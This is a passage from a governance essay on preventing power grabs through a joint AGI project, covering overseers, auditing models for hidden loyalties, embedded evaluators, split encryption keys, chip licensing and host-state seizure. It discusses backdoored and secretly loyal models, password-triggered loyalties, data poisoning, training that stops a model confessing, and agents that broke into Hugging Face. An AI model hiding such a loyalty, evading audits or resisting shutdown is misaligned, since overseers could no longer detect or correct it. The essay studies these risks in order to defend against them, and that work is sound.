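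Insiders might also be able to seize power through exclusive access to the AI, even if it has no special loyalty to them. If the project's best model is far ahead of anything outside, the few people who can use it could run thousands of copies as hackers, weapons designers and political strategists. The remedy is to give several independent groups access to the same capabilities and to keep records of how staff use them. A consolidated project makes this kind of power grab easier because its models would have no close competitors.

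An attempted coup would also increase the risk from rogue AI. The plotters would have to give AI systems weapons and authority, and remove the people best placed to notice if those systems began to pursue their own aims.

### What an overseer needs

An overseer is a body outside the project's management that may inspect the project or block its decisions. It can fail if the chief executive chooses its members, because they may be loyal to the executive. If it sees only management's reports, it will miss whatever management leaves out. Without its own engineers, it cannot tell whether management's explanations are true. If it has no authority to halt work, it can only object. If managers can dismiss its members or cancel their access after a damaging finding, the members will hesitate to make one.

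Suppose each of these five conditions (independent appointment, information, expertise, authority and protection) has an 80 per cent chance of holding in a crisis, regardless of whether the others hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. Making the legal authority certain raises it to only 41 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a new legal power achieves little for a body without staff or information.

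An overseer that can halt a project could abuse that power. It should therefore be able to stop work but not direct it, and it should have no private use of the models.

### Who should sign, from training to release

A model passes through several decisions, and an insider could exploit any of them. The table sets out one way to divide the signatures.

| Step | What the overseer should see | Who should have to agree |
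|---|---|---|
| Start training | The data, the intended behaviour, the size of the run and the conditions for stopping it | Management and the overseer |
| Accept the test results | The training records, versions saved along the way and all results, including failures | Testers who did not train the model, and the overseer |
| Use the model inside the project | Who will use it, for what, and with which safeguards removed | Management and the overseer |
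| Release it | The tests and the plan for withdrawing it | The governing board and the overseer |
| Change its instructions | The exact change and who asked for it | Two departments for a small change; the governing board and the overseer for any change in whom it obeys |

Internal use of the AI needs its own approval because a coup could begin that way. In an international project, member states might also vote on the AI's goals, but they would vote rarely, and one secret change to those goals by an insider between votes would be enough.

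Changes to an AI's instructions are easy to overlook. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the chatbot's standing instructions without authorisation and bypassed the company's review. The public noticed because the result was so odd. A change that made the model slightly more helpful to one politician might have lasted much longer.

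A board could not meet over every small correction to the model, so the overseer could approve routine categories in advance, receive an automatic record of each change and examine a random sample. Restricting the model or switching it off should need only one signature.

### Limits written into the AI

MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought provides for an expert committee to decide, if necessary, when the project has reached AGI. But the draft names no one to check compliance with its rule against loyalty to any single country or person.

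A rule about an AI's loyalty must define loyalty before anyone can check compliance. The danger is a model that would break the law or deceive its overseers for one person but not for others. Auditors can test for this by sending the same improper request in different people's names and comparing the answers. Following a user's instructions does not in itself make a model disloyal to everyone else.

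A specification could also forbid the AI to hide its work from the overseer, train an undisclosed aim into another model, or help officials stay in office unlawfully. The last rule is the hardest to apply, because people who attempt a coup usually claim that the law is on their side. A safer rule would depend on something the AI can observe. If the overseer suddenly loses access, for instance, the AI could decline all military and security work until access is restored.

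Under such rules, the AI might refuse an order, as a person might. The risk is that a misaligned AI could cite the constitution as its reason for disobeying. The specification can reduce that risk by allowing the AI to decline an order but never to resist a shutdown. A power grab usually requires the AI to act, so refusing is often enough to obstruct it.

These limits last only as long as nobody retrains the model. In MacAskill's draft, a model counts as secure only if nobody can realistically turn it into an unsafe one. With current methods, anyone who holds a model's weights can usually remove its restrictions with a modest amount of further training, so the limits also depend on who controls the weights.

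### Looking for a hidden loyalty

Auditors who can only ask the model questions have a basic problem. If a hidden loyalty affects a fraction *q* of possible test questions, the chance that *n* random questions all miss it is

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

If the loyalty affects the answer to one question in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random questions will miss it about 90 per cent of the time. Auditors would need to ask about 30,000 to reduce the chance of missing it to 5 per cent. A plotter could also tie the loyalty to a password, which random questions would almost never contain.

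Auditors do better when they have more access to the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim of giving whatever answers it believed an automated scoring system would rate highly, even if users would not want them. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim. The three teams that had the weights and training data found it, using unusual prompts, searches of the data and tools that pick out concepts inside the model. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not find it.

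Automation could let a small overseer check many models, but so far it is less reliable. Bricken and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, gave AI agents the same puzzle. A single agent found the aim in about 13 per cent of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of a coup. It is a set of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it when asked. The difficulty of the audit depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. Extra training against confession made audits harder, and someone plotting a coup would use whichever training method made them hardest.

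Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 doctored documents were enough to give models of very different sizes a hidden trigger. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and a loyalty that guides complicated behaviour would probably take more documents. But an auditor who samples a few thousand documents from a collection of billions would almost certainly miss 250.

All these experiments were easier than a real audit in one respect, because the researchers who planted the behaviour wanted a fair test. A chief executive with something to hide could falsify the training records. An overseer should therefore collect the records during training, since those management hands over afterwards may be incomplete.

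### Boards that can dismiss the chief executive

OpenAI's non-profit board had clear legal authority over the company when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. The board said he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, a major investor that had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

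The board had independence and legal power, but it had not prepared the staff or the investors, and it gave the public few reasons for acting. The employees' refusal decided the outcome. In a project where AI does most of the work, a dismissed leader would have fewer employees to rally but might still control the AI. The AI's specification should therefore define whose instructions it follows after the board removes the chief executive, who should lose access at once.

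Since OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has had the power to appoint and remove the directors of the business. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model. But halting a release can come too late, because agents can do harm during testing, as those that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did. At the time of the reorganisation, the boards of the Foundation and the business had nearly the same members, which makes it harder for one to check the other.

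The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors, can change who runs the company. But it has to act through the board, and it would first need to learn of a problem. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Such a clause weakens an overseer's protection from dismissal, especially where insiders hold many of the votes.

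### Evaluators inside the companies

A model can change every day between board meetings. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside inspectors who would work in AI companies permanently. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as misaligned as the one in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He wants developers to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. The first step would be the embedded inspectors, followed by coordination between companies in democratic countries and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

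The embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. They would check whether a company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for its rivals. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI had not presented a plan by mid-October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

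The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Amodei had said evaluators should publish their key findings without editorial control. But on 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared for their trade secrets, and one idea was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

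On 15 October, Anthropic announced terms giving six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted text. Newer evaluators get less generous terms. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

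This is much more access than METR had for a 2025 review of Anthropic, which was based on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. But the ban on seeing the models' design could matter in a search for secret loyalties. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but would generally try to share the design when a question really required it.

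#### What METR could report

METR has some independence. It takes no funding from AI companies and says it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free use of their models. However, Anthropic chose METR, and METR can do this work only while Anthropic gives it access.

The reviews published so far show how much the terms of a review matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers saw only the company's internal report.

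In a second, much deeper project, which Anthropic said was separate from the embedded team, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details could show others how to speed up AI development.

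He has a point, since publishing a recipe for faster AI development would undermine an effort to slow it down. But outsiders have to trust METR about the conclusion and Anthropic about the reason. An overseer with government security clearance, or a second evaluator with the same access, could check both without publishing anything.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's own safety rules. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. The blogger thezvi quotes her comment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

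None of this stopped a model. Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis of where it stood against its policy, so the company still decided whether its threshold had been crossed. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but they act for a public authority that can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank does not choose them.

Amodei later proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed at which AI may improve itself, and the overall pace of development. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei offers little argument for his premise that careful work can make the risks very small. If that premise is wrong, evaluators could truthfully confirm that a company had followed all its rules shortly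 before those rules failed.

Embedded evaluators also look mainly for unsafe models and broken promises. To catch a power grab, they would need to examine what the company's leaders ask the models to do, including requests the leaders consider confidential.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and designate an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

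The structure is sensible because the auditor can report to directors without going through the managers whose work it examined. But the government appoints no common auditor, and the signatories agreed on no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord is also not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The same article reports that Trump was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. He named no members and did not say what the committee could do. Basu (2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

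The wording also leaves open whose intentions the technology must follow. In the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies promised controls to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended". This promise covers a model that hacks a system nobody told it to attack. But a model that the chief executive has made secretly loyal to himself also behaves as he intended, and an auditor could approve it unless someone had first written down whose intentions count.

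| Body | Who chooses its members | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation | The release of a model |
| Anthropic's trust | The existing trustees | Nothing directly, but it can replace most of the board |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | METR, which Anthropic selected | Nothing, but it can publish |
| Outside auditors under the accord | Each company | Nothing |
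| Board committees under the accord | Each company | Nothing specified, though they must see that problems are fixed |

A company's full board can stop almost anything by instructing or dismissing the chief executive, if it finds out in time and the staff obey. Evaluators are more likely to find out, but they have to persuade someone else to act. A law could require the company to suspend a model's use in AI research whenever an evaluator judged it plausible that the model had crossed a danger threshold. The suspension would last until the board committee gave written reasons for resuming. METR's finding about the July models would have triggered such a rule, but METR published it in November, when Anthropic had already been using those models for months.

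## Splitting control of model weights and training runs among several parties

If a board or an outside evaluator tells a project to stop, the people who run the computers may refuse. MacAskill's plan for Forethought includes two technical safeguards intended to work even then. The model weights would be encrypted so that nobody could use them unless six of the nine founding countries agreed. The data centres would be split evenly between the United States and the other founding countries, with shutdown switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. Both safeguards guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres after creating AGI.

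MacAskill proposes the encryption only "if technically feasible", and a footnote in the version Forethought posted to the Effective Altruism Forum says the United States plausibly wouldn't accept the switches.

### How to split a key

The project would encrypt the model weights and divide the key, a random number of up to 78 digits, among the nine founders, because the weights themselves are far too large to divide conveniently. MacAskill suggests dividing the key with Shamir's secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, or something similar. This is better than giving each founder a strip of the digits, which would require all nine to cooperate and would let any eight who pooled their strips know most of the key.

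The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not. Suppose the secret is 5, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, here 3, and does all the arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The line is

*f*(*x*) = 5 + 3*x* (modulo 11).

The three people receive *f*(1) = 8, *f*(2) = 11 ≡ 0 and *f*(3) = 14 ≡ 3 (mod 11). Any two of them can combine their values to work out the secret, which is the line's value at zero.

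- Holders 1 and 2 compute 2 × 8 − 0 = 16, which leaves 5.
- Holders 2 and 3 compute 3 × 0 − 2 × 3 = −6, which is also 5 modulo 11.
- Holders 1 and 3 see a change of 3 − 8 = −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps. The slope is therefore 3, and 8 − 3 = 5.

A holder learns nothing about the secret from a single share. Holder 1 knows that the secret plus the slope equals 8, but a secret of 0 fits a slope of 8, a secret of 1 fits a slope of 7, and so on through all eleven possibilities. Since every slope was equally likely, every secret is equally likely too, and more computing power doesn't help.

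For six of nine founders, a curve with five random coefficients replaces the line:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*₅*x*⁵ (modulo *p*),

where *s* is the key and *p* is a prime number larger than any possible key. Founder *i* receives *f*(*i*). Six points determine the curve, while five leave every key equally likely. Any six founders who collude can unlock the weights, and any four who refuse can block the rest. Four founders who lose their shares have the same effect as four who refuse, so each would need secure backups.

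Under this arrangement, the United States' allies could unlock the weights without it, because 28 of the 84 possible groups of six founders don't include the United States. To prevent this, the scheme could give the United States a random number *r* and share *s* − *r* among the other eight founders, with a threshold of five. Unlocking would then take the United States and any five others. That is closer to MacAskill's voting rules, under which major decisions need six founders and two-thirds of the votes, a share that can't be reached without the United States.

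Whoever creates the key could keep a copy. Founders can use a refinement called verifiable secret sharing to check that their shares belong to one curve, but no calculation can prove that the creator deleted their copy. It is safer if no one ever has the whole key. Suppose one founder picks 5 and distributes the shares 8, 0 and 3, and another picks 2 and distributes 3, 4 and 5 from the line 2 + *x*. Each holder adds the two shares it received, giving 0, 4 and 8 modulo 11. The key is 7, the sum of the founders' two numbers. Any two holders can recover it, although neither founder knew it. If all nine founders contribute a number, the key stays secret as long as fewer than six of them pool what they know.

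### Unlocking without assembling the key

If six founders combined their key shares on one computer, the computer's owner could keep the key and never need their consent again. Threshold decryption avoids this by having each holder use their share to calculate a partial result. Together, the partial results decrypt one message without reconstructing the key.

The small example shows this too. Powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every eleven steps, so their exponents follow the same modulo-11 arithmetic as the shares. Suppose someone sends the number 16 together with a message multiplied by a mask, 16^5, which is 6 modulo 23. (The sender can calculate the mask from a public number, without knowing the secret 5.) To remove the mask, holder 1 returns 16^8 = 12 and holder 2 returns 16^0 = 1, both modulo 23. Squaring the first result and dividing by the second gives 144, which is 6 modulo 23, so they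 recover the mask without either holder disclosing a share.

An AI project would keep its master key split in this way and use it only to protect a second, working key that encrypts the weights. The founders could then approve each release of the working key. But a computer has to receive that key before it can run the model.

### From storage to use

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes how one company could unlock a model on a cloud provider's machines without letting the provider see the weights. A joint project could adapt the design by replacing the company's key server with servers belonging to its founders.

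1. The encrypted weights sit in ordinary storage.
2. An operator starts an approved program inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware whose memory is closed to everything else on the machine, including the operating system.
3. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it. This signed statement, called an attestation, also contains a temporary public key.
4. Each founder's server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those its government has approved. If they match, it returns its partial result, encrypted with the temporary key.
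5. With six results, the program recovers the working key and decrypts the weights inside the protected memory. It sends them over an encrypted link to the AI chips, which run the model on users' requests. Engineers call this inference.

The founders would control both when people can use the weights and what they can do with them. They could approve a program that answers questions but cannot retrain the model, so retraining the model to remove its limits on whom it obeys would require a new approval. Each founder would need to read the source code and build the program independently to confirm the program's fingerprint.

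Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show whether the model is trustworthy, so a secretly loyal model would run in the approved program just as an honest one would. The protected memory should make it harder for a rogue AI to copy its own weights elsewhere, but the AI could still do harm through the answers and actions that the program permits.

The founders also have to trust the companies that make the chips, because the signature depends on keys built into the hardware. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source prototype that combines attestations from Intel processors and Nvidia's H100 chips, so that users can rely on parties they can verify instead of one cloud provider. But both manufacturers are American, and eight of the nine founders would rely on this hardware to restrain the United States.

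### Whoever holds the machine

A chip must hold the decrypted weights to run a model in this way. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what its protection does not cover, including vulnerable programs, a compromised administrator of the key-release system, indirect leaks known as side channels, and physical attack. People with physical access have broken secure hardware before. A government that holds a running data centre may therefore be able to extract the weights. It would need to succeed only once, because it would then no longer need the encrypted copy that the six signatures protect.

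Spreading data centres across member states stops any one country from seizing all the chips, but it makes it more likely that some host will extract the model weights. Suppose the project unlocks the weights in nine countries, and each host has an independent 3 per cent chance of extracting them. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97^9, or about 24 per cent. It would be safer to unlock the best model only at a few sites guarded jointly by staff from several founders, and to use the other sites for less dangerous work.

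Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware for governing AI should be designed to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections are, because absolute protection is the wrong standard. Revealing a theft helps if the other parties still have time to respond. A state that diverts nuclear material still has to build a weapon, whereas a state that copies model weights can run them immediately on its own chips. For a joint AI project, evidence of tampering would often come too late unless the other founders could also stop those chips.

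### Keeping the whole model out of any one place

The project could divide the model itself, so that no country ever has all of it in memory. A language model passes each request through a series of layers, and different countries could hold different layers. Each country would send its intermediate results to the next.

Splitting a model's layers between distant countries would make it slow, because a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and each token depends on the last. Suppose a model normally takes 20 milliseconds per token and a message takes 50 milliseconds to travel between countries. With two countries, each token needs a round trip and takes 120 milliseconds, so a 1,000-token answer takes two minutes instead of 20 seconds. With nine countries in a ring, it takes nearly eight minutes. The project could keep the chips busy by processing many requests at once,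 but that wouldn't shorten each user's wait.

A six-of-nine rule is also much weaker for layers than for keys. If any six founders must be able to run the model and no five may hold all of it, the project must split the model into at least 126 pieces and copy each to a different group of four founders. Any five founders would then lack only one piece, which is less than 1 per cent of the model if the pieces are equal. They could probably train a replacement for it, whereas five shares of a key would give them no information about the key.

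Cryptography could in principle avoid both the physical gap and the missing-piece problem. With homomorphic encryption, a computer calculates on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. With secure multi-party computation, the founders calculate directly on their shares. They can add shares without communicating, as in the earlier example where 5 and 2 became 7, but they generally have to exchange messages to multiply. A large model performs billions of multiplications for every token.

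Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider homomorphic encryption too immature for AI inference at the required scale and speed. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, say that existing privacy techniques either reduce quality or run several orders of magnitude slower. If a method is a thousand times slower, a ten-second answer would take almost three hours. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports similar overhead for cryptographic proof that an answer came from a particular model.

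Secure hardware slows computation far less. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a 4 to 8 per cent loss of throughput on H100 chips, which shrank as the workload grew. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same machine with protection on and off. Well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3 per cent, but poor configurations lost 30 to 40 per cent. Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai, so the independent results from Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich are useful support.

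| Method | Who could obtain the whole model? | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | A host that breaks the hardware's protection | About 1–8% for inference |
| Layers in two countries | The two hosts together | Answers six times slower in the example |
| Computing on encrypted data | Only those who can unlock the key | Often a thousandfold or more |

Training is harder to protect than inference, because the weights change constantly and many chips must exchange them. Ansari reported in April 2026 that secure hardware on AI chips did not yet support work across several chips. Two months later, Asad and Grunseid described protected training on eight chips in one machine, with an overhead of 10 to 13 per cent. They did not measure links between machines, which a run on tens of thousands of chips would use heavily, or test whether the protection resists attack.

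Training across several countries is possible on a small scale. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion. These methods often keep a full copy of the model at every site, which would divide the work but leave the weights exposed.

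### Many keys to start, few to stop

As with votes, starting a model should require many keys and stopping it only a few. The case for this is even stronger with keys, because a project can resume after a pause, but nobody can get back a copy of the weights that has been taken off-site.

If any one founder can use MacAskill's switches alone, as his wording permits, they are the extreme version. If each of the nine founders had a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm each month, the project would stop needlessly about once a year. If it owned $1 trillion of hardware with a useful life of four years, every idle week would waste nearly $5 billion.

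A founder might be tempted to blackmail the others by threatening to impose that weekly loss. A country with 2 per cent of the equity would bear only about $100 million of it, so it could cheaply threaten a shutdown and demand money or access. The treaty could limit the damage by letting each founder order only one three-day pause a year on its own authority. Even if all nine used their pauses for blackmail, they could stop the project for at most 27 days a year. A longer halt would require three founders to agree. Destroying chips or deleting weights should require many more, since acting on a false alarm would do permanent damage.

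A footnote in the Forethought plan describes a variant that MacAskill credits to Lukas Finnveden and thinks the United States might find easier to accept. Each founding country would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own. This would limit blackmail, because a country with 2 per cent of the chips could threaten to destroy only those. It would also give up most of the protection against the United States, because the allies could keep their own chips from being seized but could not stop the American half from running.

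At the other extreme, Miotti would have MAGIC itself maintain the emergency switch. The consortium could use it quickly against someone else's rogue AI, but outsiders could not use it against the consortium.

Each of these switches works only if its signal gets through. Someone who has seized a data centre in Texas can cut the cable that links it to a button in Canberra.

### Chips that stop without a licence

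Engineers can avoid this weakness by making the chip shut down or slow down unless it keeps receiving new licences. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls this offline licensing. Each licence works like a temporary password for a set amount of computation. In one scheme that Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip would run at 1 per cent of its normal speed.

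*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed circuit design for a small security block inside the chip. The block generates a single-use random number, which the owner sends to the licensing authority. The authority signs the number with a secret key and returns the signature as a licence. If the signature is valid, the block adds to the chip's allowance of operations. Every operation uses up some of the allowance, and when it reaches zero the block stops an essential part of the chip. The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip is switched on. A licence can't be reused, because it is valid only for the random number that was signed.

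Each chip would contain thousands of these blocks, so an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100.

The licensing key can also be split, and Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate so that nobody can steal it from one place. The founders could then control training runs directly. If *k* of *n* founders must sign each renewal, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can stop the chips by not signing. The table assumes nine founders, weekly renewals, and a 2 per cent chance that each founder fails to respond in any week because of a network fault or an administrative mistake.

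| Signatures needed to continue | Founders who can stop the run by refusing | Accidental stops |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | About 9 a year |
| 8 | 2 | About 2 every 3 years |
| 7 | 3 | About 1 in 30 years |
| 6 | 4 | About 1 in 1,000 years |

Requiring seven signatures seems the best choice here because the accident rate is low and three worried founders can still halt the work. Accident rates would be higher if one event, such as a large cyberattack, cut off several founders at once.

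However, refusing to renew licences could take days to stop a dangerous model, because Petrie would make them valid for days so that chips keep working through a network failure. The project would therefore also need fast local off switches, at least against a rogue AI. To use licences against a host government, the founders would have to keep them short and prevent the operator from building up a large allowance.

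Petrie designed the blocks mainly to resist a secret private project with about $1 billion. He considers resisting a state that physically holds the chips a more ambitious goal, partly because the state may help design or make them. The allies would need to audit the design, then take apart a sample of finished chips to check that nobody had added a hidden way to bypass the licence.

Nvidia opposes all kill switches, arguing that they create single points of failure. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. The concern applies most strongly to a licence controlled by one party, since a thief with that party's key could license every stolen chip, and an attacker who destroyed every copy of the key could permanently disable all chips. Petrie proposes splitting keys, keeping backups in several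 countries and using different keys for different batches of chips. These measures reduce the danger but also add components that can fail.

### What engineers have built so far

No prototype combines these parts. Ansari rates multi-party control of training runs as speculative, the lowest of four grades of readiness. The open questions include how to manage the keys, who should choose the signatories and what happens when one of them doesn't answer.

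In a Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) added a kill switch to two GPU designs and verified it in chip-design code. The switch accepted authentic commands to disable or slow the chip, rejected repeated ones, and would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area. But it works only when it receives a command, so anyone who could block the command could keep the chip running. Petrie's blocks would not have this weakness, though they exist only on paper.

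A broader proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), would attach a separate "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. The processor could check rules more complicated than a licence, such as a limit on the size of a training run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes open-source hardware so that rival states could inspect the design themselves. According to the blog post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, developers showed an early prototype in November 2024, but the technology wasn't ready for deployment and no project was active when the post appeared.

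The chip industry has moved more slowly. The hardware news site Wccftech reports that Nvidia has begun to offer customers optional software that shows which country their chips are in, and that Nvidia confirmed the software has no kill switch. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expected its hardware laboratory to release a first design profile in late 2026.

A simpler version might be ready sooner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024), Petrie's earlier proposal, claimed that updating the built-in software on existing chips could allow them to support licensing within a year, if they had certain fairly common security features. Petrie now warns that such updates could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks. The updates would probably be more useful against smugglers than against a member government with its own laboratories.

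Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. Work that began at the end of 2026 would finish between 2032 and 2034, after the trillion-dollar training run that MacAskill places at the end of this decade. Chips already in American data centres would have no licence blocks, and the United States could keep using them. A project that started before the metering was ready would have to rely on split keys, existing secure hardware and guards from several countries. These might delay a government that wanted the weights, but probably could not stop it.

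## When the host state takes over the project

Chips that stop working without the founders' signatures are years away, so an early joint project on American soil would have to rely on law and on what the other founders could threaten to withhold. A host government also has milder means of control than sending soldiers into a data centre, and in 2026 the United States used several of them on its own AI companies. The companies kept their staff, data centres and model weights, so none of these actions was a seizure, but each shows a way a joint project could lose its independence.

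### From export rules to soldiers

International organisations normally ask their hosts for immunities, which are exemptions from parts of national law. The standard text is the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations. It makes the UN's buildings and archives inviolable, protects its property from search, requisition and expropriation, and exempts its officials from immigration restrictions. An AI project would need such protections to cover its models and computing too. The table lists a host's options from the mildest to the most severe.

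| What the host can use | What the treaty would have to forbid | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Export rules | Licences for sharing models between the project's sites, members and staff | The host's courts, or international arbitrators |
| Limits on foreign staff | Visa refusals and nationality tests | Courts or arbitrators; members could also call their own people home |
| Withdrawal of inspectors' access | Any limit on when inspectors enter or what they see | The other members, by withholding keys or chip licences |
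| Compulsory production orders | Orders to serve the government first | Courts, if the project's managers refuse and sue |
| Nationalisation | Taking the project's property, even with compensation | Courts or arbitrators, though they may award only money |
| Physical seizure | Entry by police or soldiers without the director's consent | Courts, if there is time and the government obeys; otherwise members who can still stop the chips |

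American courts could enforce these promises only if they were part of American law. Congress can override a treaty, and the President can withdraw immunities that rest only on the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, who was due to address the UN General Assembly in New York. Most members considered this a breach of the host's obligations but could not compel Washington to issue the visa. The Assembly moved the debate to Geneva, but an AI project would not have that option because it could not move its data centres.

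The draft treaty in Forethought's plan contains no immunities. It would also have private companies develop the AI under contract, and an organisation's immunity does not automatically cover its contractors. An American contractor would remain subject to laws such as the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President make companies put government orders first. The US government could use this power to fill the project's chips with military work without owning any part of the project. The Act's rules let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't normally supply. A contractor might use this rule to refuse to build a model without safeguards, but the Commerce Department could direct it to accept the order.

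Ownership can shift to the state gradually. The US government took 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and President Trump has since said he had considered a stake in Nvidia, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, quotes him on making AI companies "a partnership in this revolution". Small stakes leave the managers in charge, but a government can influence managers without owning shares. Mint reports that Nvidia's board reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, less than two weeks after removing him, allegedly under intense lobbying from the White House. A joint project should therefore copy CERN's rule that neither the director nor the staff may take instructions from a government.

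Courts have reversed a seizure before. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 55 days later that he had no such power, and he returned them. Steel mills could not have helped Truman resist the ruling, but a President who controlled the world's most capable AI might be able to ignore one.

### The American actions of 2026

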